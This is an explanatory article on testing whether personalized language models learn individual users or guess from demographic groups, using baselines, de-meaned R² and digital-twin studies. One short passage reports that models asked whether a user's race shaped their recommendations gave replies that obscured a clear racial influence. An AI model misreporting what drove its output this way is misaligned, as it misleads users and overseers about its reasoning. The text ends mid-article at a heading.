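# How to test whether a model learned a person or a demographic guess

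## What is the difference between learning a person and guessing from a group?

Personalizing a language model means adapting its output to the person using it. The model can do this by drawing on what the user has shown about their own preferences, or by sorting the user into a demographic group, by age, gender, race, nationality or class, and answering as it would for a typical member. Either process can raise the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), so it is impossible to tell from the score alone which one the model used.

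Suppose two 34-year-old women with nursing degrees, Ana and Marta, ask an assistant how a fixed-rate mortgage works. Ana wants three sentences, and Marta wants a long explanation with a worked example. A model that has only their age, gender and education must answer both the same way, so the best it can do is guess from the group and give the kind of answer that women of that age and education usually want. A model that gives Ana the short answer and Marta the long one has picked up something about each of them that their demographics do not contain. It may still have done so by a shortcut, and much of the testing in this field looks for shortcuts.

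### How information about a user reaches a model

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless a developer builds a way for it to do so. The simplest way is to put text about the user into the prompt. A profile is a short description of the user that may include demographic attributes, preferences or both. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles built from ten attributes, including age, gender, marital status, profession, physical and mental health, emotion and preference. Such a list mixes facts about a group with facts about a person and doesn't mark which is which.

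A user history is the record of what one user wrote, chose or rated. Histories grow long, so many systems store them outside the model and retrieve only the passages that resemble the current question. This kind of memory is now common, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have it, as Wang and colleagues note. Developers can also fine-tune a model on a user's data, which means training it further so that its weights hold the information and the prompt no longer has to include it. Some research systems instead compress the history into a few lists of numbers that enter the model along with the question.

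A commercial assistant combines several of these. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user writes), files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each response, so two answers to the same user may rest on different information.

### Stated and inferred attributes

Users state some of their attributes outright, and models infer others. A student who asks which universities to consider may say that they are Black, mention volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities, or write in a dialect associated with Black Americans. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues studied all three in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024). Each is a demographic cue, which is anything in the input that signals group membership. Names and past conversations can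 also be cues, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares them with explicit descriptions.

Implicit personalization is adapting to an attribute that the model inferred and the user did not state. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American user, so the answer is brown. If the question used "colour", the answer would be black and white. Under their formal criterion, implicit personalization occurs if changing the user's background changes the distribution of the model's answers while the meaning of the question stays fixed. The criterion applies whether the change helps or harms the user. Jin and colleagues consider the football case a benefit, but consider it a harm if a model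 adapts to a student's socioeconomic background in a way that worsens their education. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses "second-order personalising" to mean much the same thing, a model adjusting to its own inferences and going beyond the information it received.

The difference does not depend on whether the user stated an attribute or the model inferred it. Marta may state that she is 34, and the model may then guess from her age group by assuming that she wants what other 34-year-olds want. If Ana answers three long replies with "shorter, please", a model that infers she likes brevity has learned something about her, even though she never stated that preference.

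A model can also use evidence about a person to guess their group. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT an invented user's opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked questions on other subjects. The answers differed along party lines, with more about "economy" and "local" for the user with Republican opinions and more about "democracy" and "global" for the user with Democratic ones. The comparison was small and mostly qualitative, but ChatGPT apparently took the four opinions as signs of a typical partisan and then assumed other opinions that the user had never expressed.

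### One preference in four parts

Suppose Ana and Marta each rate the same long answer about mortgages from 0 to 100. Their ratings split into four parts, shown here with invented numbers.

| Part | Ana | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Population average: what all users give this answer | 60 | 60 |
| Group deviation: how far users like them differ from that | +4 | +4 |
| Person-specific signal: the stable remainder, which neither average predicts | −24 | +21 |
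| Noise: whatever would change if they rated it again next month | +5 | −2 |
| Rating | 45 | 83 |

A model that predicts the population average, 60, misses Ana's rating by 15 points and Marta's by 23. A model that uses their group predicts 64 and misses each by 19. The average error is 19 points in both cases, so the group information doesn't help for this pair. It moves the prediction four points closer to Marta's rating but four points further from Ana's. The two ratings average exactly 64, however, so an evaluation that compared only group averages would give the group guess a perfect score. A model that had learned each woman's stable taste would predict 40 for Ana and 85 for Marta and miss by 5 and 2 points, which is noise that no predictor can be expected to remove.

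The proportions vary with the question. When groups differ sharply, the group deviation may be large. In that case, a group guess is a sensible start if nothing else is known about the user.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, uses a similar split. It starts with the item mean, the average human answer to one question, and treats everything else as a person's deviation from it. Asking people the same question twice separates the stable part of the deviation from the noise. The study then divides the stable part into a general tendency to answer high or low and a remainder tied to the particular question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but like cilantro less. This remainder is close to what people ordinarily mean by taste, and it was by far the larger share of the stable part in the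 study's data.

### Reward models and baselines

Much of the research on individual preferences works with reward models. A reward model is a model that developers train to predict which of two responses a person prefers. It gives each response a score, and the difference between the scores becomes a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

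An ordinary reward model takes no information about who is asking. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares this to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average. If 60 people in 100 always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the long one, giving everyone the same answer pleases at most 60 of them, while a model that correctly predicted each person's preference would please all 100.

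Personalized reward models are meant to learn individual preferences by giving each user their own weights on a common set of features. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write those weights as a shared population term plus a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a model of the population, and comparing it with the full model measures what the deviations contribute.

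The stripped-down version serves there as a baseline, a simpler predictor to compare with the full system. One baseline is the item mean, which gives the same prediction for everyone. Another is a demographic-only baseline, which uses only a user's group attributes. If a system with Marta's whole history does no better than a demographic-only baseline, its score gives no reason to think that it learned anything about Marta. Weak baselines make a system look better than it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, recommend comparison with a strong pooled model, trained on everybody's data together, because in their work improving the pooled model helped more than adding personal information did.

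### Five cheaper explanations

If a personalized system scores well, or its score rises when developers add user data, it may have learned its users. Five other explanations would require the system to have learned less, and each needs its own kind of test.

- The model may have learned the population average. Training on many users' ratings teaches it what people in general like, and its predictions improve for nearly everyone. Subtracting each question's average human answer from both the predictions and the real answers, before comparing them, takes this advantage away.
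- It may be predicting the group average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, describe models whose answers move toward the group centroid, the typical set of answers of a demographic group, and away from the individual. A demographic-only baseline shows how much of the score such a guess can earn.
- The history may supply topics and nothing more. Someone whose past articles are all about politics will probably write about politics again, and a model can exploit that without any grasp of the person. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, point out that a stranger's history usually differs in subject matter as well as in taste, so the test is to substitute the history of another user with similar topics.
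- Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. A model that picks up the habit predicts the numbers better without knowing which response anyone prefers. Scoring the order in which a person ranks responses exposes this, because a shift that applies to all of someone's ratings leaves their order unchanged.
- The model may have memorised its training users. A familiar history can work like a name tag that calls up the answers which that user gave during training. Testing on held-out users, none of whose data went into training, rules it out.

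The rating habit is stable and individual, so it belongs to the person-specific signal in the four-part split, but it doesn't help in choosing between a short answer and a long one.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model would pass the others. A model that stereotypes may still do well on held-out users, since they have an age and a gender too. Subtracting the population average leaves the differences between groups. Replacing a user's history with a random stranger's changes the topics, group and taste at once, so any of these could cause a drop in accuracy.

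### Who bears the errors

A guess based on a person's group is wrong by however much that person's preference differs from the group's, so the errors are small for typical members and large for everyone else. A good average hides these errors. Zhong and colleagues observe that a model can align closely with a group's average and still be wrong about every individual in it.

ChatGPT's age prediction is one example, although it is meant to protect minors, not to learn anyone's tastes. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses and the times of day they use the service. It can move an account into the teen version even if the user gave a date of birth at sign-up. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is imperfect and lets adults verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection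 feature is misfiring* reported that the system had placed some adults in the teen version, and suggested that late-night use or an interest in teen-related topics might be enough to trigger it. If so, the adults who have to prove their age are those whose habits are unusual for adults.

Those users at least receive a notice, but other profiling is harder to see. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They found no user request to remember anything for 96% of the entries, and about 28% held personal data as European law defines it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that about 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. Users can inspect and delete what ChatGPT has saved, but OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a response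 may not include everything that shaped it.

Asking the assistant is not enough either. Kantharuban and colleagues had models from 2024 recommend universities and neighborhoods, then asked whether the user's race had influenced the choice. The replies obscured an influence that was clear in the recommendations.

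## How much does group membership reveal about one person?

Two groups can differ in their averages while the difference tells us little about any one member. Suppose that women with Ana and Marta's background give long answers an average rating of 64, that a second group averages 54, and that the ratings in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. A survey of a few hundred people would easily detect the gap. But if we pick one person at random from each group, the one from the first group gives the higher rating only about 64% of the time. For two bell curves of equal width, the chance is

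P(member of A rates higher than member of B) = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations (0.5 in this case), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table also shows how much of the variance (the squared spread of all ratings) comes from group membership if the groups are the same size.

| Gap between averages (d) | Chance that the member of the higher group rates higher | Share of variance due to group |
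|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 6% |
| 1 | 76% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 50% |

With a gap of 0.5, a predictor that guesses 59 for everybody has a typical error of 20.6 points. Using each person's group lowers the error to 20 points.

If the curves are lopsided, the person from the group with the higher average can even give the lower rating in most pairs. Suppose 80 out of 100 people in one group give a rating of 50 and the other 20 give 100, while everyone in a second group gives 55. The first group has the higher average, 60, but four out of five of its members rate lower than anyone in the second group.

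Drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups is called the ecological fallacy. In the classic case, from 1950, the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more likely to be illiterate, because immigrants had settled in states where the native-born population read well. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, gives a newer case in which life satisfaction is lower in more religious nations (a correlation of −0.50) but higher among more religious individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies* includes a small made-up dataset in which two variables correlate at 0.998 across group averages and at −0.07 across people.

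### The dispute over annotators

Researchers have mostly tested whether demographics help predict one person's judgments by studying annotators, the people who label texts for training models. Two studies from 2023 used the same collection of online comments, which about 17,000 Americans had rated for toxicity, and reached opposite conclusions.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a language model to predict each annotator's rating on a five-point scale. From the text alone, its average error was 0.88 points. Adding a sentence about the annotator's demographics cut the error by about 10%, to 0.79. Adding answers to a short survey about online habits and opinions instead worked equally well, and adding both reduced the error to 0.69. Adding only an annotator ID to the text raised the error slightly, to 0.92.

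The ID result probably reflects how the model received the individual information rather than how useful that information is. The dataset had no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of survey and demographic answers and put it in front of the text. A language model can draw on earlier training text about a "55-64 year old" parent, but it has to learn what an arbitrary ID means from this dataset. An earlier system built to handle IDs reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset.

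In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) started with a model that had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators, trained on that person's own ratings. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. As a control, they assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes. The models with real groups did not perform significantly better than the original model or the models with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

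The main difference is the baseline. Fleisig and colleagues asked whether demographics help a model with no information about the annotator, while Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether they help one that already has about 17 of the annotator's ratings, so both answers can be right. The attributes also differed, since Orlikowski and colleagues left out race, religion and politics. When Fleisig and colleagues tried attributes singly, gender, age, education and LGBT status each did worse than the text alone, so the studies hardly disagree on those four. The best single predictor in Fleisig and colleagues' study was the annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, which is not a demographic attribute.

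In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reopened the dispute using the same comments. They argue that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each, and that single attributes are too coarse. Their model, which uses the full combination of attributes, scored 0.645 on F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1). A model with one layer per annotator scored 0.543, and a text-only model scored 0.486.

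There are two reasons to be cautious about this gain. First, it depends heavily on the component that reads the text. With RoBERTa, which Orlikowski and colleagues used, the text-only model reached 0.613 and the lead shrank to about 0.03. Second, at least 1,765 of the 2,656 annotators in the test also had ratings in the training data. Few people share the same full combination of attributes, so the model may have partly recognised individuals. Orlikowski's group investigated that possibility in 2025 with annotators absent from training.

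Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, used different annotators for training and testing, and shuffled demographic attributes among annotators as a control. Scores ran from 50 (chance) to 100 (perfect). In the most favourable of four setups, real attributes raised the score from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled ones gave 64.5. In the other three, the gain was below 0.2. Demographics helped most when annotators had largely agreed about the training texts but disagreed about the test texts. Adding demographics to a prompt lowered the score in five of six comparisons.

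More detail doesn't reliably improve predictions either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that models predicted consumer behavior with 62% accuracy when given only an age and a gender, but with 51% accuracy when given elaborate customer profiles written by experts.

### How much there is to explain

These gains are small partly because demographics explain little of the variation in people's ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression on ten annotation datasets to measure how much of the variance in ratings came from "persona variables", meaning demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. The share was below 10% in nine of them. The exception, at 10.6%, was the toxicity dataset used in both 2023 studies, so their dispute concerned a dataset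 where persona variables matter more than usual. Between 25% and 70% of the variance came from neither the text nor the persona variables. A simple regression can miss effects that depend on combinations of attributes, so the true shares for persona variables may be somewhat higher.

The result is very different for voting, where the same method explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, although the predictors included political attitudes as well as demographics. We therefore can't infer much about party choice from a result for toxicity ratings.

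*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small effects in three datasets, one of which Hu and Collier had also used. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Annotators agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and two from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

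Even so, demographics clearly improved the models' estimates of how a whole population would judge a text. When prompted models also reasoned about the annotator's background, their squared error on population judgments fell from 0.191 to 0.128, while their accuracy on individuals barely changed (0.587 to 0.588). This is because personal quirks cancel out in an average. If each judgment has a random remainder with variance σ², the remainder in the average of n judgments has variance σ²/n, so a small group effect becomes visible. Individual users would hardly notice the gain, because the information about each person is no better.

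A few of a person's own judgments can reveal much more about them than group membership does. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed data from about 20,000 people who had judged faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells. Given 10–20 judgments by a new person, a model usually predicted that person's other judgments better than the population average did. The gain was modest for faces (the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.62 in one dataset) and larger for art, and Higashi detected none for smells. What the model learned about people had little to do with their demographics. Its summary of a person's taste in faces predicted well whether they preferred male or female faces. But when the summary was used to identify which of four groups they belonged to, defined by sex and sexual orientation, it was right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by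 chance.

*ExpertIVS* (2026) suggests the same is true of values. Once a language model had a written description of someone's values, removing their demographics lowered its accuracy in predicting survey answers only from 90.78% to 90.54%.

### A starting guess that fades

None of this means that a system should ignore groups. On a user's first visit there are no judgments to learn from, and the system has to assume something. Orlikowski and colleagues, for all their negative results, accept that group attributes can serve as "base rates or priors". A prior is an estimate made before seeing evidence about the case at hand, and statistics has a standard rule for revising one:

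estimate = w × (user's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of observations of the user, τ² is the variance between members of the group, and σ² is the noise variance, or how much one observation varies around the user's long-run average. For a random member of the group, the expected squared error in estimating their true taste is τ² using the group average and σ²/n using their own average. Weighting the two averages in inverse proportion to these errors gives the formula for w. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the user's own average toward the group's.

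Suppose τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, so single observations are quite noisy. Then w is 0.2 after one observation, 0.5 after four, and 0.8 after sixteen. Ana's group averages 64 and her first rating of a long answer is 45, so the estimate moves only to 60.2. If her average is 40 after sixteen ratings, the estimate is 44.8. A good system should therefore rely less on the group average as evidence arrives, and should make this shift faster when group members differ more from one another, but language models may or may not behave this way.

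The formula also shows that a group prior helps little once a user has a history. If group membership explains 6% of the variance in people's true tastes, starting from the group average instead of the population average lowers the expected squared error by 6% for a new user, but by only about 1% after sixteen observations. That fits the 2023 results, since the annotators in the study that found no benefit had each supplied about sixteen ratings. For a question like party choice, the early advantage would be far larger.

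### Objections to using the group at all

A group prior that improves overall accuracy can still reduce accuracy for some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnea. The model's overall error fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but its error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

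One cause is that simple models add one correction for being young and another for being female, and the sum may be wrong for young women. In an invented example in the paper, including age and sex in the model cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are for young women, for whom the original model made no errors.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a minimum standard called fair use. Every group that discloses an attribute should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a model that ignores the attribute, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to be another group. With a standard type of model, at least one group fell significantly short of this standard in four of six clinical datasets. One simple remedy is to give the affected group the predictions of the model that ignores the attribute.

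A developer must first detect the harm, which may be impossible. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how reliably a test can establish that every group benefits. These limits tighten as the number of attributes grows and the groups shrink. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a study with 10,000 users would average about ten people per group. A developer could not show that each group gains from such detailed profiles.

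Using group attributes also raises a problem of consent. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people would not willingly disclose an attribute that makes predictions about them worse, so a model that uses it anyway is coercive. The usual remedy is to let users withhold the attribute. This works when users report their race on a form, but not for implicit personalization, because they can't withhold what a model infers from their spelling or name.

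Some people would object even to an accurate guess made with permission. Ana may feel that the answer she gets should depend on what she has said and done, not on what other women her age prefer. This objection is serious, but a system that ignores her group still needs a starting guess, and the population average is also made of other people's preferences, mostly those of the largest groups. Fleisig and colleagues built their model because a majority vote on whether a text is offensive can override the views of the people the text targets. They also warn against assuming that everyone in a group agrees. Ana's objection is stronger once the system has a history of what she has said and done, because the group guess then adds almost nothing to accuracy.

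Many users also state an identity because they want the system to use it. Someone who mentions being Muslim when asking for recipes would have little use for a list of pork dishes, and a Black student may mention their race in the hope of hearing about historically Black universities. A model should use what these users say about themselves, but only where it is relevant to the request. The student hasn't asked for cheaper universities or simpler explanations, and a model that offers them is again guessing from the group.

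## How can a model score well without knowing the person?

Some responses please almost everybody and others almost nobody, so a model that can tell them apart will predict most people's ratings fairly well, even with no information about those people. Suppose Ana, Marta and two other users, Tom and Raj, rate three responses from 1 to 5. Response A is clear and correct, B contains an obvious mistake, and C is long and detailed.

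| Response | Ana | Marta | Tom | Raj | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The simplest predictor gives everyone the item mean. It is half a point off for every rating of A and B and one point off for every rating of C, so its average error is 0.67 points. Researchers often convert such errors into normalised accuracy:

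normalised accuracy = 1 − (average error / range of the scale)

The scale has a range of 4, so the item means score 83%. We can also correlate predicted and actual ratings across the three responses, separately for each person. The correlation is 0.87 for each of Ana, Marta and Raj and 0.96 for Tom. The average is 0.89. The item means predict the same three ratings for everyone, so a model can get both of these high scores without knowing the person.

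A rival model could predict the item means for A and B but, for C, predict 1 for Ana and Raj and 3 for Marta and Tom. Each prediction for C is one point too low, so the rival's accuracy is also 83%. But its predictions distinguish the people who like long responses from those who don't, and an assistant needs that distinction to choose between a short reply and a long one. Normalised accuracy doesn't reward the rival for making it.

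### Removing the average

One remedy is to compute the correlation across people separately for each item. On response C, the rival's correlation is 1. The item-mean predictor's correlation is undefined because its predictions don't vary across people, and evaluators can count it as zero.

De-meaned R² combines all the questions in one figure. For each person and item:

actual deviation = the person's answer − the item mean

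predicted deviation = the prediction − the item mean

de-meaned R² = (correlation between actual and predicted deviations, over all persons and items)²

The item-mean predictor's deviations are all zero, so it again scores 0, while the rival scores 0.40. If we instead subtracted the average of the rival's own predictions for each item, it would score 0.67, because its consistently low predictions for C would no longer count against it. Ahn and colleagues, who use this measure in their study of simulated survey respondents, subtract the human average from both. In their main analysis, the alternative would have raised the score only from 4.44% to 5.70%.

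The measure gives a score of 1 even to a predictor whose deviations are all half the right size, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. It also requires many people to have answered the same item, which is normal in a survey but rare in chat logs, where each user asks something different. A correct guess based on someone's group still earns full credit.

### The best possible score

Nobody could reach a de-meaned R² of 100%, because part of every deviation is noise. Researchers estimate the limit by asking people the same questions twice. Call the stable part of a person's deviation s and the noise e. On the second occasion s is the same and e is new, so the correlation between the two answers, once we subtract the item means, is

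retest correlation = variance of s / (variance of s + variance of e)

The best possible predictor would output s, and its squared correlation with an answer is the same ratio. The unsquared retest correlation is therefore the upper limit on de-meaned R².

The data for such a calculation come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 500 questions to 2,058 Americans in four waves. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biased judgment. The fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions, typically about four weeks after people first answered them. For the 49 questions that suited the analysis, Ahn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.612. So 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations is stable, at least over a month, and 38.8% is noise. Because someone's earlier answer also contains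 noise, even that would score only about 37% as a prediction (0.612 squared).

The stable 61.2% consists of 6.4 points for a person's general tendency to answer high or low and 54.8 points for reactions to particular questions. A model that learned only this general tendency could therefore reach about a tenth of the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on what people are asked. It was about 75% for questions about their own support for ten policies, but about 52% for 29 of the other questions. A ceiling taken from another survey may therefore be quite inaccurate.

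### Digital twins against the item mean

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given one real person's survey answers or interview and predicts how that person would answer new questions. Toubia and colleagues built twins of their participants and reported an accuracy of 71.72%. People reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy, so the twins seemed about 88% as accurate as the people themselves. The only simpler predictor in the comparison was random guessing, which was 59.17% accurate.

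Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation and added the item mean, a predictor that ignores who is answering. By their calculation, the item mean reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, while the language model, which was given hundreds of each person's answers, reached 89.0%.

The same thing happened in all four datasets. The first comes from 19 new studies that Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran with 1,784 of the same participants in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, and the second is the original survey. The third is a 2016 US election survey, with predictions by GPT-3. The fourth is a collection of 210 social-science experiments. Developers fine-tuned a model on 170 of them and held back 40 for testing.

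| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Language model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Original twin survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Held-back experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean scored 1.1 to 2.9 points higher. Accuracy is defined differently in some rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

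The item mean had an advantage over the language model, because Ahn and colleagues calculated it from other people's answers to the same question, which the model never saw. The model is the more useful tool, since it can at least try to predict answers to a question that no one has answered yet, and the item mean can't. But because the item mean reached 76.9 with no information about the person, the model's score of 75.8 gives no reason to think that it used any.

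Nor does losing to the item mean show that the model knew nothing about its users. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The model had a little real information about each participant and still lost, partly because its predictions varied too much for what it knew. If its averages are right, its squared error relative to that of the item mean is

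relative error = 1 + k² − 2kr

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual deviations, and k is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of people's answers. In the 19 new studies, k was typically 0.63 and r about 0.24, which gives roughly 10% more squared error than predicting the item mean for everyone. Squared error is lowest when k equals r, so a model with such weak information should have made much smaller adjustments for each person. It would then have had about 6% less squared error than the item mean.

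Researchers often treat variety as a sign of individuality. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of 164 outcomes, and they propose matching the human spread as a benchmark for progress. That benchmark is sensible for simulating a population, but pursuing it can make predictions of individuals worse, as happened when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, according to Ahn and colleagues.

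Few evaluations would catch a model that scores well without knowing the person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of survey respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, and none of those reported the item mean as a baseline.

### Improvements that accuracy misses

Accuracy can also miss something that a model has learned. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three amounts of information about each participant: none, 14 demographic attributes, or the full survey history (about 128,000 characters). The table also includes the de-meaned R² that Ahn and colleagues calculated from the same runs for the 133 questions with a suitable scale.

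| Information about the participant | Accuracy | Correlation within items | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.60% |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.21% |
| Full survey history | 0.748 | 0.197 | 3.05% |

Random answers scored 0.629, so meaningful differences in score fall within a narrow range. Going from demographics to the full history raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant, but it raised the correlation within items by about a third and de-meaned R² by nearly two fifths. The correlation isn't zero even with no information about the person, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model could respond to those differences.

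These runs used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and randomness in the answers weakens any correlation. At a temperature of zero, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with no information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full history, about twice the score with demographics alone. Accuracy with the full history was 0.752 at temperature zero, barely above the 0.746 with demographics at the higher temperature.

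The clearest example is a question about feeling a lack of control. The correlation between predictions and answers rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full history, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Like the rival in the worked example, the twins with the full history were better at predicting who would answer higher than whom, but their predictions were still about as far from the actual answers.

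Only part of the doubling reflects knowledge of people's tastes. Ahn and colleagues also measured how much of each kind of stable signal the model recovered. With the history added to the demographics, the model recovered 1.55 points of variance from people's general tendency to answer high or low, up from 0, and 4.31 points from the question-specific part, up from 3.11. These figures come from separate calculations and don't add up to de-meaned R², but they suggest that at least half of the improvement came from learning whether people tend to answer high or low.

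The results also suggest that much of the question-specific signal the model recovered was group knowledge. A person's group can predict how they will react to a particular question, and demographics alone recovered 3.11 of the 4.31 points. The full history added 1.2 points, compared with an estimated 47.8 points of stable question-specific signal in these studies.

Peng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the twins stereotype. They point out that answers based on the full history were closer to answers based on demographics (an average distance of 0.132) than to answers based on no information (0.175) or to the participants' real answers (0.252). But a model that used its information properly would produce the same ordering. The history includes the demographics, so such a model's answers would normally be closer to its demographic guess than to its uninformed one. The distance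 to the real answers also includes noise and everything about a person that the history doesn't reveal. The figures are compatible with stereotyping, but we should also expect them from a model that has learned only a little beyond the demographics.

The best-known twin study, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, included a demographic baseline. It simulated 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and tested the simulations on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the results as fractions of the participants' own retest accuracy: 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone. The interview improved accuracy, but demographics alone reached almost nine tenths of its score. Without an item mean for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.74 required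 demographic information. Peng and colleagues add that overlap between the interviews and the survey questions could explain part of the gain, and that the data are not public.

### How much a history could reveal

The scores seem to be low both because the histories contain little about how a person would answer the new questions and because language models use the histories badly. For comparison, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that guards against overfitting, to the same histories. For each question, they trained it on other participants' answers, which the language model did not have, and then used it to predict the answers of people outside the training data. On the original twin survey, the regression reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4%, compared with the language model's 5.3%.

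So the histories held about 10 points of signal that the language model missed. Another 46 points separate the regression from the ceiling of 61.2%. A better method might recover some of them, but the histories probably don't contain the rest. Peng and colleagues found a similar limit with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees. Even after training on 650 participants' answers to the same question, its average correlation within items was below 0.29.

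Personality scores, intelligence tests and risk preferences describe a person in general terms, but most of the stable signal is specific to particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of this question-specific signal, while the language model recovered about 10%. The model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variance in people's own support for ten policies, but 0.4 of 49.7 points for 29 of the other questions.

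That pattern should make us cautious about the successes too. The participants' histories included their party and ideology, which predict policy views well. The election survey had the highest de-meaned R² of the four datasets, mostly because of ideology and party identification, where the model explained 21% and 19% of the variance, compared with 0.05% for patriotism. A high de-meaned R² on political questions may therefore reflect a good guess about a typical partisan.

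Newer models did not close the gap. With full histories, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models scored between 2.2% and 3.4% in the 19 new studies, no better than the best runs of the older GPT-4.1. These four models are from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

Fine-tuning improved predictions for the experiments used in training but not for new ones. In the collection of social-science experiments, one fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the experiments it was trained on and 0.7% on the 40 held back. A model without this training scored 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

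Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone, and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the models. The best of their 60 configurations had an average correlation within items of 0.59, three times the figure from the 19 studies. The panel covers matters such as employment, family and household equipment, so many of the test questions were probably closely related to questions in the person's history. For example, someone's job helps predict their working hours. Accuracy was again the less sensitive measure, since asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation but left accuracy unchanged.

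### Pulling answers toward the group

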